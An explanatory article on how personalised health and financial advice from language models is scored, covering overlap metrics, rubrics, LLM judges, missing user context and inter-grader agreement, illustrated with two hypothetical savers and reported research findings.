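# Scoring personalised advice and plans from language models

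## What is being scored, and against what

A language model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of text how to reply to what a person types. Many people now use these models, usually through a chatbot, to decide what to do about their health, money, work and families. Developers and outside researchers grade this advice to compare models and catch harmful answers. Advice is harder to grade than most of what models write, because its quality depends partly on who receives it.

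People commonly ask chatbots for personal advice. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 US adults for the Pew Research Center in June 2026. They found that 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, and 25% used them to work out what was causing their symptoms. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, covers other subjects as well. Anthropic ran an automated classifier over about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026 and found that in roughly 6% of them, someone was asking what they personally should do. Of those conversations, 27% concerned health and wellness, 26% careers and 11% personal finance. These shares are approximate because Claude's users are not a cross-section of the public and the classifier makes mistakes. Anthropic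 also lists credit card debt among the high-stakes subjects that people bring, and calls it an open question what good guidance from AI is and how to measure it.

### Two savers

Suppose two people type the same question, word for word: "Should I put my spare money into my credit card debt or into savings?" Ruth has a permanent job, and her parents would lend her money the same day if she needed it. Owen's shifts change from week to week, and when his daughter's chronic illness flares up, he stays at home with her and earns nothing. Their finances are otherwise the same: each has £1,500 to spare, no other savings, and £3,000 owing on a card that charges 24% a year. A savings account would pay 4%.

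The model's advice to both of them is to put the whole £1,500 towards the card debt. Over a year, ignoring compounding, that avoids £360 of interest, while the same money in savings would earn £60. Paying down the card therefore leaves them £300 a year better off, or £25 a month. This is good advice for Ruth, because she can ask her parents for help if her boiler breaks.

Owen gains the same £25 a month but loses his only cash. When his daughter next has a bad spell, he cannot pay the rent. Paying down the card has freed some credit, but his landlord does not take cards, so Owen falls into arrears or takes out an expensive short-term loan. The answer has harmed him even though its statements and arithmetic are correct. The two cases differ in user context, meaning the facts about a person, such as income, health, duties, preferences and place, that change which advice is good for them.

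Published guidance splits on the same point. MoneyHelper, a guidance service backed by the UK government, recommends paying off credit cards before saving when the debt costs more than savings earn, provided the person has access to money in an emergency and faces no high penalty for repaying. Ruth meets that condition and Owen does not. The American magazine Fortune generally advises building an emergency fund before paying off card debt, so that readers don't fall behind on their accounts during a hard period. The CFPB, the US regulator for consumer finance, names no fixed sum. According to its guide, *An essential guide to building an emergency fund*, the amount a person needs depends on their situation, and even a minor shock can have a lasting effect on someone without savings if it turns into debt. A test-writer's answer key would therefore depend on which of these pages they copied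 it from.

### Why a reference answer works for a sum and fails for advice

Suppose Ruth had asked how much interest £1,500 of debt costs in a year at 24%. The answer is £360, whether Ruth, Owen or anyone else asks. That figure can serve as a reference answer, which is an answer fixed in advance as correct that a grader compares other answers with. Exact match, the strictest comparison, accepts only an identical string of characters, so it would reject "£360.00" or "360 pounds". A program can fix this by standardising the format first. In *Training-Free Test-Time Contrastive Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), the scoring program extracts the final answer from each reply and standardises its formatting before making the comparison.

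No such fix exists for advice, because two good replies of several paragraphs will almost never share their wording. Researchers who want an automatic score have therefore often measured how much an answer's wording overlaps with the reference's. *WILSON* (2026), a paper on generating pathology text, describes the usual measures. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words and ignores their order. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occur in the same order in both texts, with or without gaps. BLEU-4 combines the proportions of the answer's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also appear in the reference, and penalises answers shorter than the reference.

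Let the reference answer for Ruth be "Pay off the card first, then build savings." Here is how two possible replies score against it.

| Reply | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | BLEU-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Build savings first, then pay off the card." | 100% | 50% | 47% |
| "Clear what you owe at 24% before putting anything aside." | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The reply with the opposite advice uses the same eight words as the reference and gets full marks on ROUGE-1. The reply that agrees with the reference shares no words with it and scores zero on every measure. These sentences are contrived, and longer texts are rarely scored so badly, but real data show the same weakness in a milder form. *RECOM* (2026) applied such measures to the answers of five small open models to 11,528 questions from the discussion site Reddit. The models' average ROUGE-L scores ranged from 16.7% to 21.8%. When the researchers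 shuffled the pairs, so that each answer was compared with the references for a different question, the averages were still 11.7% to 12.8%. So more than half of the score had nothing to do with the question. The measures reliably separated real pairings from random ones, but they barely separated the models, and which model came first depended on the measure. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) also cites several earlier studies in which overlap scores correlated poorly with human preferences on long answers.

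Newer measures such as BERTScore compare numerical representations of words in context, so they give credit for a paraphrase. That would help the second reply in the table, but it wouldn't help Owen. Even a perfect comparison of meaning needs a reference, and one that tells people to clear the card first is right for Ruth but wrong for him. Someone could write a separate reference for each of them, but that would require context about the user that the question alone doesn't provide, and several different plans might suit Owen equally well.

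### The grading chain

Most serious attempts to grade advice therefore replace the model answer with a rubric, a written list of criteria, usually weighted. The person or model that applies the rubric is the grader, who may be an expert, a lay person or a language model. A language model in this role is called an LLM judge. The grader normally marks each criterion as met or not met. One criterion for the savers might be "Checks whether the user could cover an emergency before recommending that all spare money go to the card." Ruth and Owen could receive quite different answers that both meet it.

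From the person's question to a published figure there are six steps, and each can fail in its own way.

1. A particular person asks a question. The test may keep the question and drop the person, which turns Ruth and Owen into a single case.
2. The model answers. Models can reply differently to the same words on different occasions, so the one answer under test may be better or worse than what the next user gets.
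3. Someone chooses the standard, whether a reference answer, a rubric or a general scale. It may leave out the very thing that matters to this user, such as Owen's rent.
4. A grader applies the standard to the answer. The grader may misread the answer, or may have to guess at a fact that the criterion depends on.
5. The marks become a score. Poor weights can let several points for clarity and tone outweigh one dangerous recommendation (the arithmetic of rubrics has its own section).
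6. Someone averages the scores over many cases. If 90 of 100 test users resemble Ruth and ten resemble Owen, a model that always answers "card first" is right 90% of the time and fails everyone in Owen's position.

HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that OpenAI released in 2025 for testing models, is a large-scale example of the middle of the chain. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed its 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. Each judgment records whether one physician thought a model's response to a conversation met a criterion. The judgments cover 29,511 cases, each consisting of one criterion applied to one response, and typically two physicians judged each case. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Such disagreement is evidence of a problem somewhere between the first step and the fourth, but it does not show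 where. The criterion may be vague, the conversation may lack a fact the physicians needed, or the physicians may hold different views about good care.

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) isolates the person at the start of the chain by holding the other links fixed. The researchers collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to questions about health and money, such as how to choose between paying off debt and investing. An LLM judge then rated the safety of every answer from 1 to 7, both with only the question and answer (context-blind) and with a description of the particular user added (context-aware). For the most vulnerable users, adding the description lowered the ratings of the same answers from about 5, "safe", to about 3, "somewhat unsafe".

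Part of that two-point drop may come from the grading instructions and not from the judge's reading of the profiles. The instructions for context-aware grading said that highly vulnerable users might score a point lower than the general scoring rules suggested. The drop is still in the direction that the case of Ruth and Owen would suggest.

### Reliability and validity

A useful score is both reliable and valid. A score is more reliable the less it changes with the grader, the occasion or the sample of questions. Validity is how well the score measures what its makers say it measures, which here is whether the advice is good for the user.

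Reliability is much the easier of the two to measure, and two statistics recur in the research. Cohen's kappa measures how much two graders agree beyond what is expected by chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from the graders. Neither statistic measures whether the scores are correct. The section on agreement gives the formulas.

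The example of the savers shows how much the two properties can differ. Two financial advisers grade four answers to the question about spare money, two of which recommend the card and two savings. The advisers see the question and the answers but know nothing about who asked. Their single criterion is "Recommends the course that leaves the user better off." Both advisers have a steady income and picture a client much like themselves, and both mark the card answers as met and the savings answers as not met. They agree on every answer, so kappa is 1.

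All eight marks are right if Ruth sent the question and wrong if Owen did, but kappa is 1 either way. In Owen's case, a third adviser with the same information would probably add four more wrong marks, and so would an LLM judge. To find the error, someone would need evidence from outside the grading, either a description of Owen's circumstances or news of what happened to him after he took the advice.

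If one adviser pictures Ruth and the other pictures Owen, they disagree about all four answers and kappa drops to −1, its lowest possible value. Asking them why they differed would quickly reveal that the question lacks a fact on which the answer depends. The advisers who agreed would never have revealed this, yet by the usual reading of kappa their grading is far better.

Reliability is still necessary. If the advisers had marked answers by tossing coins, their marks would match the truth about half the time regardless of who had asked, and no one could use them to tell a good answer from a bad one. Low reliability limits how valid the marks can be, and removing that limit doesn't guarantee validity.

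The same distinction applies to published results. Kempermann and colleagues found that scores fell for vulnerable users in all six combinations of three models and two subjects, and they offer this consistency as preliminary evidence that their judge is reliable. They also say that not having checked the judge against expert judgment is a fundamental limitation. A single judge using one set of instructions could produce an equally consistent pattern even if the instructions were wrong.

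## How missing facts about the user distort scores

The model may lack facts about the user when it writes its answer, and the grader may lack them when marking it. Missing facts are easier to overlook on the grader's side, because a grader who knows nothing about the user can still give a confident score. Researchers have studied both cases by giving a profile of the user to either the model or the grader, but not both.

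### The same answers with and without a profile

Kempermann and colleagues withheld the user's profile from the model and varied what the grader knew about the user. They collected Reddit posts on subjects such as debt, weight loss and caring for a parent, and used language models to turn the posts into plain questions with no personal details. They tested 48 questions, six on each of four health themes and four financial themes. The profiles covered 14 facts, including income, debt, health, family and social network, with three profiles at each of three levels of vulnerability. The grader, OpenAI's o3 model, rated how likely the advice was to cause harm, how severe the harm would be and how good the safeguards were, and gave an overall safety score from 1 to 7.

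The table shows average scores for answers the three models gave in 2025. Within each row, the answers are the same and only the judge's information and instructions change.

| Subject and model | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance, GPT-5 | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
| Finance, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.62 | 5.36 | 4.36 | 2.86 |
| Finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.91 | 5.60 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
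| Health, GPT-5 | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Health, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| Health, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |

Showing the judge the user's profile lowers the score by 1.8 to 2.2 points for highly vulnerable users. For users with low vulnerability, it raises the score by about 0.7 points in finance and 0.1 to 0.3 in health, so grading without the profile was, if anything, too strict with them. The fall is better supported than the rise, because the judge's instructions allowed it to subtract a point for highly vulnerable users and add one for users with low vulnerability. That adjustment is too small to explain a fall of about two points, but it could explain the entire rise.

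One of the profiles describes Aisha, who is 17 and has recently regained a healthy weight after anorexia. The question is how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The model recommends a calorie deficit, weighing once or twice a week and measuring the waist every fortnight. It mentions disordered eating only in the last line. Most people could follow this advice safely, but for Aisha the weighing and measuring could trigger a relapse.

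James's case is less clear. He is a delivery driver with two children, an irregular income of $18,000 a year, no savings and $3,500 of card debt, and he asks whether to invest or save a small inheritance. The model tells him to put the money in a savings account while he thinks, then to build an emergency fund and pay off expensive debt. Kempermann and colleagues consider the savings account harmful, because it earns about 4% while the card charges more than 20%. But James has the same unsteady pay, dependants and lack of cash that made it dangerous for Owen to put everything towards the card, so he might need some cash in the bank. A grader who has the profile still has to reason well from it, and the researchers did not check their judge against experts, who might have disagreed with it about James.

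### Putting the facts into the question

Users might get better advice by telling the model about themselves. Kempermann and colleagues tested this in a second experiment by adding one, three or five facts from the user's profile to each question. They chose the facts using two rankings. Professionals ranked them by how much they mattered for safety, and 100 members of the public ranked them by how likely they would be to mention each one.

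With five facts in the question, scores for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4. With the facts that professionals thought most relevant, the gap between blind and informed grading shrank from 1.7–1.9 points to 0.7–0.9 in finance, and from a little over 2 points to about 1.3–1.4 in health. The abstract of an early version of the paper reported "no significant improvement", which does not match these results. According to the abstract published in July 2026, neither way of choosing facts could fully close the gap. This is a better summary because the narrowing was statistically significant but partial.

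The remaining gap is about as large as the one-point deduction the instructions allowed. That deduction alone could explain the whole gap in finance, but the gap in health is slightly too large for it. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that disclosure fails than the paper suggests.

Five facts might also not be enough because they can leave out something important. On questions about debt, the public's top five were income, debt, savings, occupation and age. Someone who followed that list for Owen would mention his shifts but not his daughter's illness, which comes under family situation. The professionals did include family situation. Neither group's top five included social network, which would cover the loan Ruth's parents offered. The rankings also record what people say they would disclose, which may differ from what they type when they are worried about money.

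### When the grader always has the profile

In *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) did the reverse, always showing the grader the full profile and varying only the model's information. Their test set, PENGUIN, has 14,000 scenarios in seven areas of life, including health, money, careers and relationships. Half come from Reddit posts and half are synthetic. Each profile has ten fields, such as age, economic situation, mental health, history of self-harm and current emotion. Six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, answered every question twice, once with the profile and once without.

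The grader, usually GPT-4o, marked each answer from 1 to 5 on sensitivity to risk, empathy and fit to the user, and the final score is the average of the three. Across the models, the score rose from 2.79 without the profile to 4.00 with it. Wu and colleagues report this as a 43.2% improvement, but the percentage is hard to interpret because the scale starts at 1, not 0. The gain is 1.21 points, or 30% of the 4-point range.

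Some of that gain follows from the scoring method. An answer earns marks for fit by using relevant facts from the profile, and a model that never saw the profile can do that only by luck. Wu and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-4o, with human annotators on 350 cases. Its scores closely tracked theirs, with a correlation of 0.92 and a Cohen's kappa of 0.69. This is good evidence that the judge uses a profile much as people do, but it doesn't show what happened to anyone who followed the advice.

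The two designs therefore measure different things. Kempermann and colleagues held the answers fixed in their first experiment, so they could estimate how much blind graders misjudge them, but not whether a better-informed model would have written something safer. PENGUIN can estimate how much a model gains from having facts about the user, but it has no blind grader, so it can't show how misleading an ordinary test would have been.

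PENGUIN also shows that some facts raise scores much more than others. When Wu and colleagues gave the models a single field, the average score rose from 3.12 to 3.97 with mental health and to 3.90 with emotion, but only to 3.33 with gender. They then tried all 120 ways of choosing three fields out of ten in each of 50 scenarios. Picking the best three for each user scored higher than always supplying the three that were most useful on average. Some of that difference is luck, because the highest of 120 noisy scores tends to be too high.

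RAISE is a method for choosing which facts to ask the user for. For a question q, it looks for the set of facts U that maximises Safety(q, U), the expected safety score of the answer, while keeping the number of facts within a budget B. A search program does the slow part in advance. It tries different orders of questions on sample cases, has a model answer with the facts gathered so far, and stores the order that led to the best scores. When a new user writes in, RAISE looks up the orders stored for similar questions and asks for the first fact. The model then checks whether it has enough facts to answer safely. If not, it asks for the next one.

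RAISE asked 2.7 questions on average and raised the mean score from 2.86 to 3.77. Most of the improvement came from letting the model ask questions before answering, which brought the score to 3.56 with an average of 2.5 questions. The stored question orders added the other 0.21. However, these users were profiles, and real users may tire of questions or refuse to discuss self-harm.

### Context can change which model wins

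Missing context can also reverse a judgement about which of two models is better. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) took from well-known test sets 1,881 questions that three language models had all judged to need more context. It represented the context as follow-up questions with answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", one follow-up question is whether the user has hypertension. Human graders and LLM judges then chose between two models' answers under three conditions. The table gives the results for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, as percentages of the questions on which most graders agreed. The rest were ties.

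| Who had the context | Humans preferred GPT-4o / Gemini | LLM judges preferred GPT-4o / Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 40 / 49 | 39 / 53 |
| Graders only | 41 / 51 | 54 / 46 |
| Graders and models | 53 / 33 | 68 / 32 |

Without context, both kinds of grader preferred Gemini. The LLM judges switched to GPT-4o when they were given the context, even though the responses had not changed. The human graders switched only when the models also had the context and could adapt their responses. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that LLM judges treat the follow-up answers as a list of requirements, which magnifies small differences. People are more willing to call a tie when both responses are good enough.

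Context also increased agreement between graders, by 3 to 11 percentage points among LLM judges and by 3 to 9 among human graders. Most of the human gains were too small to be statistically significant with 100 questions per pair. Missing context raises disagreement among physicians too (see the section on agreement). Graders with context also cited style or length less often, and content more often, when explaining their judgments.

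*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) defines a judge's sensitivity to context as the share of its verdicts that flip when it receives extra information. In that test, the extra information only explains unfamiliar terms and the correct verdict stays the same, so a flip can either correct a mistake or introduce one. With Ruth and Owen, the extra information changes the correct verdict, so a judge that never flipped would be wrong about one of them.

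In a fourth arrangement, the model has the context and the grader doesn't. This can easily happen when a chatbot remembers earlier conversations and someone grades a single reply. Suppose the model tells Owen to keep £1,000 back for the weeks when his daughter is ill. A grader who doesn't know Owen has a daughter may conclude that the model made her up.

For *PersEvalBench*, Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) wrote 403 synthetic conversations, each with one reply that used the user's history properly and one that misused it. When they deleted the relevant parts of the history from a sample of 50, the share of good replies that LLM judges wrongly marked as faulty rose by 55 percentage points. Deleting the same number of unrelated turns changed that share by only 2 points.

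The judges missed some neglected facts even when they had the user's full history. In 36 cases where a reply neglected a relevant fact, human annotators identified the fault 94% of the time, while Kimi K2.5, the best of the four judges with published results, did so 64% of the time. The judges often detected a problem but labelled it as the opposite fault, too much reliance on the user's history. Highlighting the relevant passages helped only slightly. Kimi K2.5 was better than the annotators at recognising overuse of personal information (70% against 56%). Liu and colleagues built their conversations around everyday service tasks, so the figures may not apply to medical or financial advice.

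### Credit for answering, asking or covering several cases

A model that lacks a fact about the user can give a complete answer anyway, ask for the fact, or give advice for each possibility. If it took the last approach, it might tell either of the two savers, "If you could get cash in an emergency, clear the card. If not, keep a reserve first." Graders need a rule for scoring each kind of reply.

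Some scoring rules allow only two labels for a reply. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (Kim et al., 2025) tested 18 models on 1,936 pairs of a user profile and a request. In a typical pair, a user with alcohol use disorder wants to buy beer. A judge labelled each reply as a refusal or as fulfilment. The safety score S is the percentage of harmful requests that the model refused, and the helpfulness score H is the percentage of harmless requests that it fulfilled. The overall score is their harmonic mean, 2SH/(S + H), which is low if either score is low. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in early 2025, had S = 63.8 and H = 69.5, for an overall score of 66.5. The average safety score was 18.6.

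This rule is workable for buying beer but would be a poor one for Owen, who needs different advice rather than a refusal. The judge would also have to label a clarifying question as one or the other, so the model would get no credit for asking a good question.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), which tests models that work with both images and text, lets the model either answer or ask a question. The grader marks an answer in the usual way, and gives a question 1 point if it addresses the ambiguity and 0 if it doesn't. Under such a rule, "Could you cover an emergency?" would earn a point and "What is your favourite bank?" would not. However, a model could earn full marks by always asking, even when the user had already supplied the fact.

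To decide when a model should ask a question before answering, testers need to weigh the burden of the question against the harm it could prevent. Let p be the share of users for whom the usual answer is wrong, h the harm that a wrong answer does, and c the burden of a question in time, annoyance and lost privacy. Answering at once does an average harm of p × h per user, so asking is better when c is smaller than p × h. If ten users in 100 are like Owen, and a wrong answer costs each of them £200 in late fees and loan charges, the average loss from not asking is £20 per user. A quick question about emergencies is a much smaller burden than losing £20. A question about the user's age would be about as much of a burden as the one about emergencies, but would prevent almost none of the harm.

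Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026), in *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, say a model should first use what it already knows about the user. If it lacks a fact, it should state the assumption behind its answer and name the alternatives that matter. It should ask only when it has no basis for an answer. Stating the assumption and alternatives is often easy for Indian mutual funds, the paper's subject. One fund returned 14.72% a year to people who bought it directly and 13.97% to those who went through a distributor, and a short reply can give both figures with labels.

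Graders tend to pass replies that answer one version of a vague question without saying so, such as a reply that gives the return on a single investment to someone who invests monthly. In a study by Yadav and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol, acting as judge, passed 42 of 52 such replies. The figures were real and answered the question as worded. To catch these replies, a rubric probably has to require the model to say which version it answered, though the researchers did not test such a rubric.

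In one experiment, a prompt made a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, check its data against the question before replying. Wrong answers fell from 38 to 9 out of 53, but questions back to the user rose from 1 to 33 and plainly correct answers fell from 11 to none. The model asked in 21 of 53 cases where the data already contained everything it needed. Whether the prompt would look like a great success or a complete failure depends on whether a test counts only wrong answers or only correct ones.

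Covering several cases avoids the delay, but it makes the reply longer and leaves the user to work out which case applies. Owen, for example, might tell himself that he could manage in an emergency. Two versions of the advice about a mutual fund fit in a sentence, but a health question with five unknown yes-or-no facts has 32 combinations. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), whose method lists interpretations with an answer to each, acknowledges that no single format suits every user and application.

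### Grading what happens after the question

A clarifying question is only useful if the model gets an answer and uses it. In *FinInteract* (2026), a set of 173 ambiguous financial questions, models were right 93% to 95% of the time when the test supplied the missing information. When they had to obtain it themselves, the best model was right 28.9% of the time. Models can fail even after they have the information. Yadav and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 to look up an investor's decisive details before working out the proceeds or tax on a sale. It looked them up in all ten runs but gave the wrong figure each time. A scoring rule that checked only whether the model sought the details would have given it full marks. Yadav and colleagues had selected GPT-4.1 because it failed in earlier trials, and newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, handled the same cases correctly.

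In *The Severance Problem*, Litvak and Liu (2026) also graded the next turn. They wrote 30 requests for advice and listed the missing facts that mattered for each, marking those that could make the recommendation unsafe. For someone who wants to train for a marathon, it helps to know how much free time they have, but a heart condition could reverse the advice. Only the judge, GPT-5.2, saw the lists. Each of the five models answered with and without a prompt naming six kinds of facts it might not know about a person, such as health, deadlines and dependants.

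When the models had some stored information about the user, the prompt lowered the usefulness of their first replies by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, because they asked questions before giving advice. The researchers then answered the questions from one model, Claude Sonnet 4, and graded its second reply. With no stored information about the user, its first replies had scored about the same with the prompt (3.24) as without it (3.22). After a second turn, it scored 3.51 with the prompt and 3.12 without it. Grading only first replies would have shown no benefit from the prompt, and would have ranked the better approach lower when the models had stored information.

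### The cost of supplying context

The facts that improve a score most are often the most private. In PENGUIN they were mental health, emotion and history of self-harm. Wu and colleagues treat every fact as equally burdensome to ask for, and acknowledge this as a limitation, since most people would mind describing a suicide attempt more than giving their age. Litvak and Liu warn that a checklist of what a model doesn't know about someone could also be used to extract personal information, and they recommend explicit consent.

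Adding partial information about the user to a test can also lead models to invent facts. In Litvak and Liu's tests, a short summary of the user raised the share of replies containing invented facts from at most 1% to between 3.7% and 11.7%, depending on the model. The prompt listing the unknowns reduced it to between 1.7% and 4.0%. Graders need the full profile to detect these errors.

Privacy is also one reason researchers invent users. Real profiles are scarce. Only 0.4% of the Reddit posts that Wu and colleagues examined filled at least seven of their ten fields, and people who reveal that much in public may not be typical. GPT-4o wrote the questions for the synthetic half of their data, extracted the profiles from Reddit, did most of the grading and was one of the models tested, so any blind spot it has could affect several stages. Malaviya and colleagues also used models to write their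 follow-up questions, and human reviewers considered about 76% of those questions important.

An LLM judge may not be able to replace the user's own judgement, even when it has real context about them. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four LLM judges saw the same material as people who had used a personalised research tool, and tried to predict which outputs those people had disliked. The judges did no better than always guessing the more common answer. The test covered satisfaction, not safety, but a test with invented users could not reveal this kind of error.

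The number of combinations is the other obstacle. Nine profiles and 48 questions make 432 profile-question pairs for each model. If each of the 14 facts in Kempermann and colleagues' profiles had just two possible values, there would be 16,384 different profiles and about 786,000 pairs. Kempermann and colleagues suggest giving priority to vulnerable users and high-stakes questions. Testers can also leave out facts that don't affect the advice. Yadav and colleagues call a missing fact material only if changing it moves the correct answer by more than a set tolerance. For open-ended advice, Litvak and Liu's lists of facts that could make a recommendation unsafe serve a similar purpose. On the savers' question, a test could begin with two profiles that differ only in whether the person could get cash in an emergency, without varying age, religion or education.

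## How a rubric turns expert judgement into a number

A grader who knows all about Owen still has to decide what a good answer to him should contain and how much each part matters. With a rubric, experts make those decisions in advance, and the grader only checks the answer against each criterion. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) describes a large public set of such rubrics for law and finance. For the data company Scale AI, 182 professionals wrote its 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria.

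### Writing the criteria

The legal contributors all had a law degree, and the finance contributors had a master's degree, the CFA qualification or at least six years' experience. They wrote questions that they or their clients would ask, and a rubric for grading the model's answer. In about 30% of the tasks, the question comes at the end of a longer conversation. Few of the questions resemble Owen's, because the person asking is an expert in 74% of the finance tasks and 53% of the legal ones.

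A rubric has between 10 and 30 criteria, with a median of 16 in finance and 17 in law. Akyürek and colleagues told the rubric writers that each criterion should check only one thing, include all the information a grader needs, and be objective enough that most readers would agree on whether an answer meets it. Criteria could not overlap, since an answer would then lose points twice for one mistake, and together they had to cover everything in a perfect answer.

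Each criterion carries a weight from −10 to +10, excluding zero. The author picks one of six levels of importance, then a whole number within that level's range. "Critically important" criteria, without which an answer fails, get +8 to +10. "Important" ones get +4 to +7, and optional extras get +1 to +3. Three negative levels mirror these, with −8 to −10 for errors that make an answer invalid, harmful or unethical.

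A second expert reviews and edits the task, a program checks whether the criteria follow the writing rules, and reviewers read a random sample. The published samples show that the rules are still hard to follow. In one, a lawyer asks how to defend a client in New Hampshire whom the police arrested for recording an officer. Four of the "critically important" criteria are about whether the officer could expect privacy, so an answer that leaves out this argument loses points four times. A finance sample gives 10 points for naming all four steps in a list, and an answer that names only three gets none.

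### From marks to a score

Suppose a professional who knows about Owen's shifts and his daughter writes a short rubric for his question. The model's advice is to put the whole £1,500 towards the card, because Owen will be £300 a year better off.

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explains that the card's interest costs more than savings would earn | +10 | Yes |
| Warns that moving the debt to a cheaper card can carry a fee | +6 | No |
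| States in pounds what the user gains in a year | +4 | Yes |
| Recommends putting all the money towards the card, leaving no cash for an emergency | −8 | Yes |

"Met" is bad news in the last row, because the criterion describes a mistake. Let E be the sum of the weights of all the criteria the answer meets, and P the sum of all the positive weights. The score for the answer is

E / P = (10 + 4 − 8) / (10 + 6 + 4) = 6 / 20 = 0.30.

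A perfect answer scores 1, and one that meets no criteria scores 0. Scores can also be negative: an answer that did nothing except recommend leaving Owen without cash would get −8/20, or −0.40.

A model's overall score is the average over all its answers. Akyürek and colleagues raise this average to 0 if it is negative, but leave negative scores for individual answers unchanged. Scores of 1.00 and −0.40 therefore average 0.30. Raising the negative score to 0 first would give an average of 0.50 and hide how bad that answer was. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the same rule for HealthBench, from which PRBench took it.

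PRBench also has a min-normalised score, which runs from the worst possible result on a rubric to the best. Let N be the total size of the penalties, which is 8 here. The score is then

(E + N) / (P + N) = (6 + 8) / (20 + 8) = 14 / 28 = 0.50.

The ordinary formula would give the answer this score if the author had rewritten the penalty as a reward of +8 for leaving the user some cash. Unlike the min-normalised score, the ordinary score therefore depends on whether an author writes "makes this mistake" or "avoids this mistake". Oddly, though, a blank answer gets a min-normalised score of 8/28, or 0.29, because it makes no mistakes.

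Both formulas rank the answers to a single question the same way, but they can rank models differently overall. Suppose that under the ordinary formula, model A beats model B by 0.25 on Owen's question and loses by 0.20 on a question with no penalties, so A has the higher average. Min-normalising shrinks A's lead on Owen's question to 0.18 and leaves the other gap unchanged, so B then has the higher average. Akyürek and colleagues use the min-normalised score only to compare models on types of criteria, such as financial accuracy or handling uncertainty. Some rubrics have only penalties of a given type, so P is zero and the ordinary formula doesn't work.

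The best of the 20 models tested in 2025 scored 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law. On the hardest half of the tasks, the top scores were 0.39 and 0.37, with GPT-5 or GPT-5 Pro in first place. An LLM judge, o4-mini, graded the answers (the section on language models as graders covers how closely it matched experts). A score of 0.39 means that the model earned 39% of the available points after penalties, not that 39% of its advice was right. A cautious, incomplete answer could get the same score as a thorough one with a serious error.

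### What expert endorsement leaves untested

As a final check, experts who had not written the tasks marked "agree" or "disagree" for each criterion, depending on whether it was well constructed, accurate and relevant. They agreed with 93.9% of the criteria, which is good evidence that few are wrong or irrelevant.

Reviewers' agreement with the criteria is not evidence that the rubrics are complete. Suppose whoever wrote Owen's rubric had not thought about emergencies and left out the last row. The other three criteria are accurate and relevant, so a reviewer could endorse all of them. The model's answer would then score 14/20, or 0.70, although it would still leave Owen unable to pay his rent. Reviewers judging each criterion in turn may notice that one is missing, but they cannot record this by answering "agree" or "disagree". The check also did not test whether the weights were right.

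Other ways of testing rubrics also fail to detect missing criteria. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, borrow a measure from educational testing called the content validity ratio. A panel of N experts votes on whether a criterion is essential, and if n of them vote yes, the ratio is (n − N/2) / (N/2). It is 1 if everyone votes yes, and 0.6 if four out of five do. Aich and colleagues took 60 rubrics written by human experts, deliberately damaged them in various ways, and looked at how this and 16 other measures changed. When they deleted criteria, the average ratio of the remaining ones held up. They could detect the deletions mainly from the smaller number of criteria, but only by comparison with the intact rubric, which someone testing a new rubric doesn't have.

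A better test for missing criteria is to compare the rubric's score with an expert's opinion of the whole answer. If an adviser who knows Owen thinks the "card first" answer is dangerous but it scores 0.70 on the rubric, a criterion is missing or has the wrong weight. A study of medical notes, described below, used a version of this test, and almost half of the rubrics failed.

### Criteria that do not fit the answer

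The model's reply to Owen never suggests moving the debt to another card, so it is unclear whether the reply failed to warn him about the fee or whether the warning doesn't apply. A grader who can only choose "met" or "not met" will probably choose "not met", and the reply scores 0.30. If the grader could drop the criterion, the criterion's 6 points would be removed from the denominator and the reply would score 6/14, or 0.43. Neither choice is clearly right, because a very helpful reply might have mentioned a cheaper card.

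*RAR²* (2026), a study by Tencent and several universities, measured how common this is. Two experts marked each pairing of a criterion with an answer, drawn from 100 PRBench examples, as pass, fail or drop, where "drop" meant that the criterion should not count towards that answer's score. A third expert settled disagreements. The final label was "drop" for 12.57% to 14.55% of the pairs, depending on the model used as judge. The share shouldn't depend on the judge if the experts labelled the same pairs, so the safest reading is roughly one in seven or eight. The answers came from a small model in training, and better answers might fit the criteria more often.

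The study aimed to improve training. Developers increasingly use rubric scores as a reward. A model writes several answers to a question, a judge scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the ones that scored well. If the judge's verdict on a criterion changes when it rereads the same answer, the model learns partly from noise. On HealthBench, over 40% of the criteria were unstable in this way.

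The method has the judge mark every answer K times on each criterion. Let φ be the intraclass correlation of the verdicts. The reliability of the average of K verdicts is then

ρ = Kφ / (1 + (K − 1)φ).

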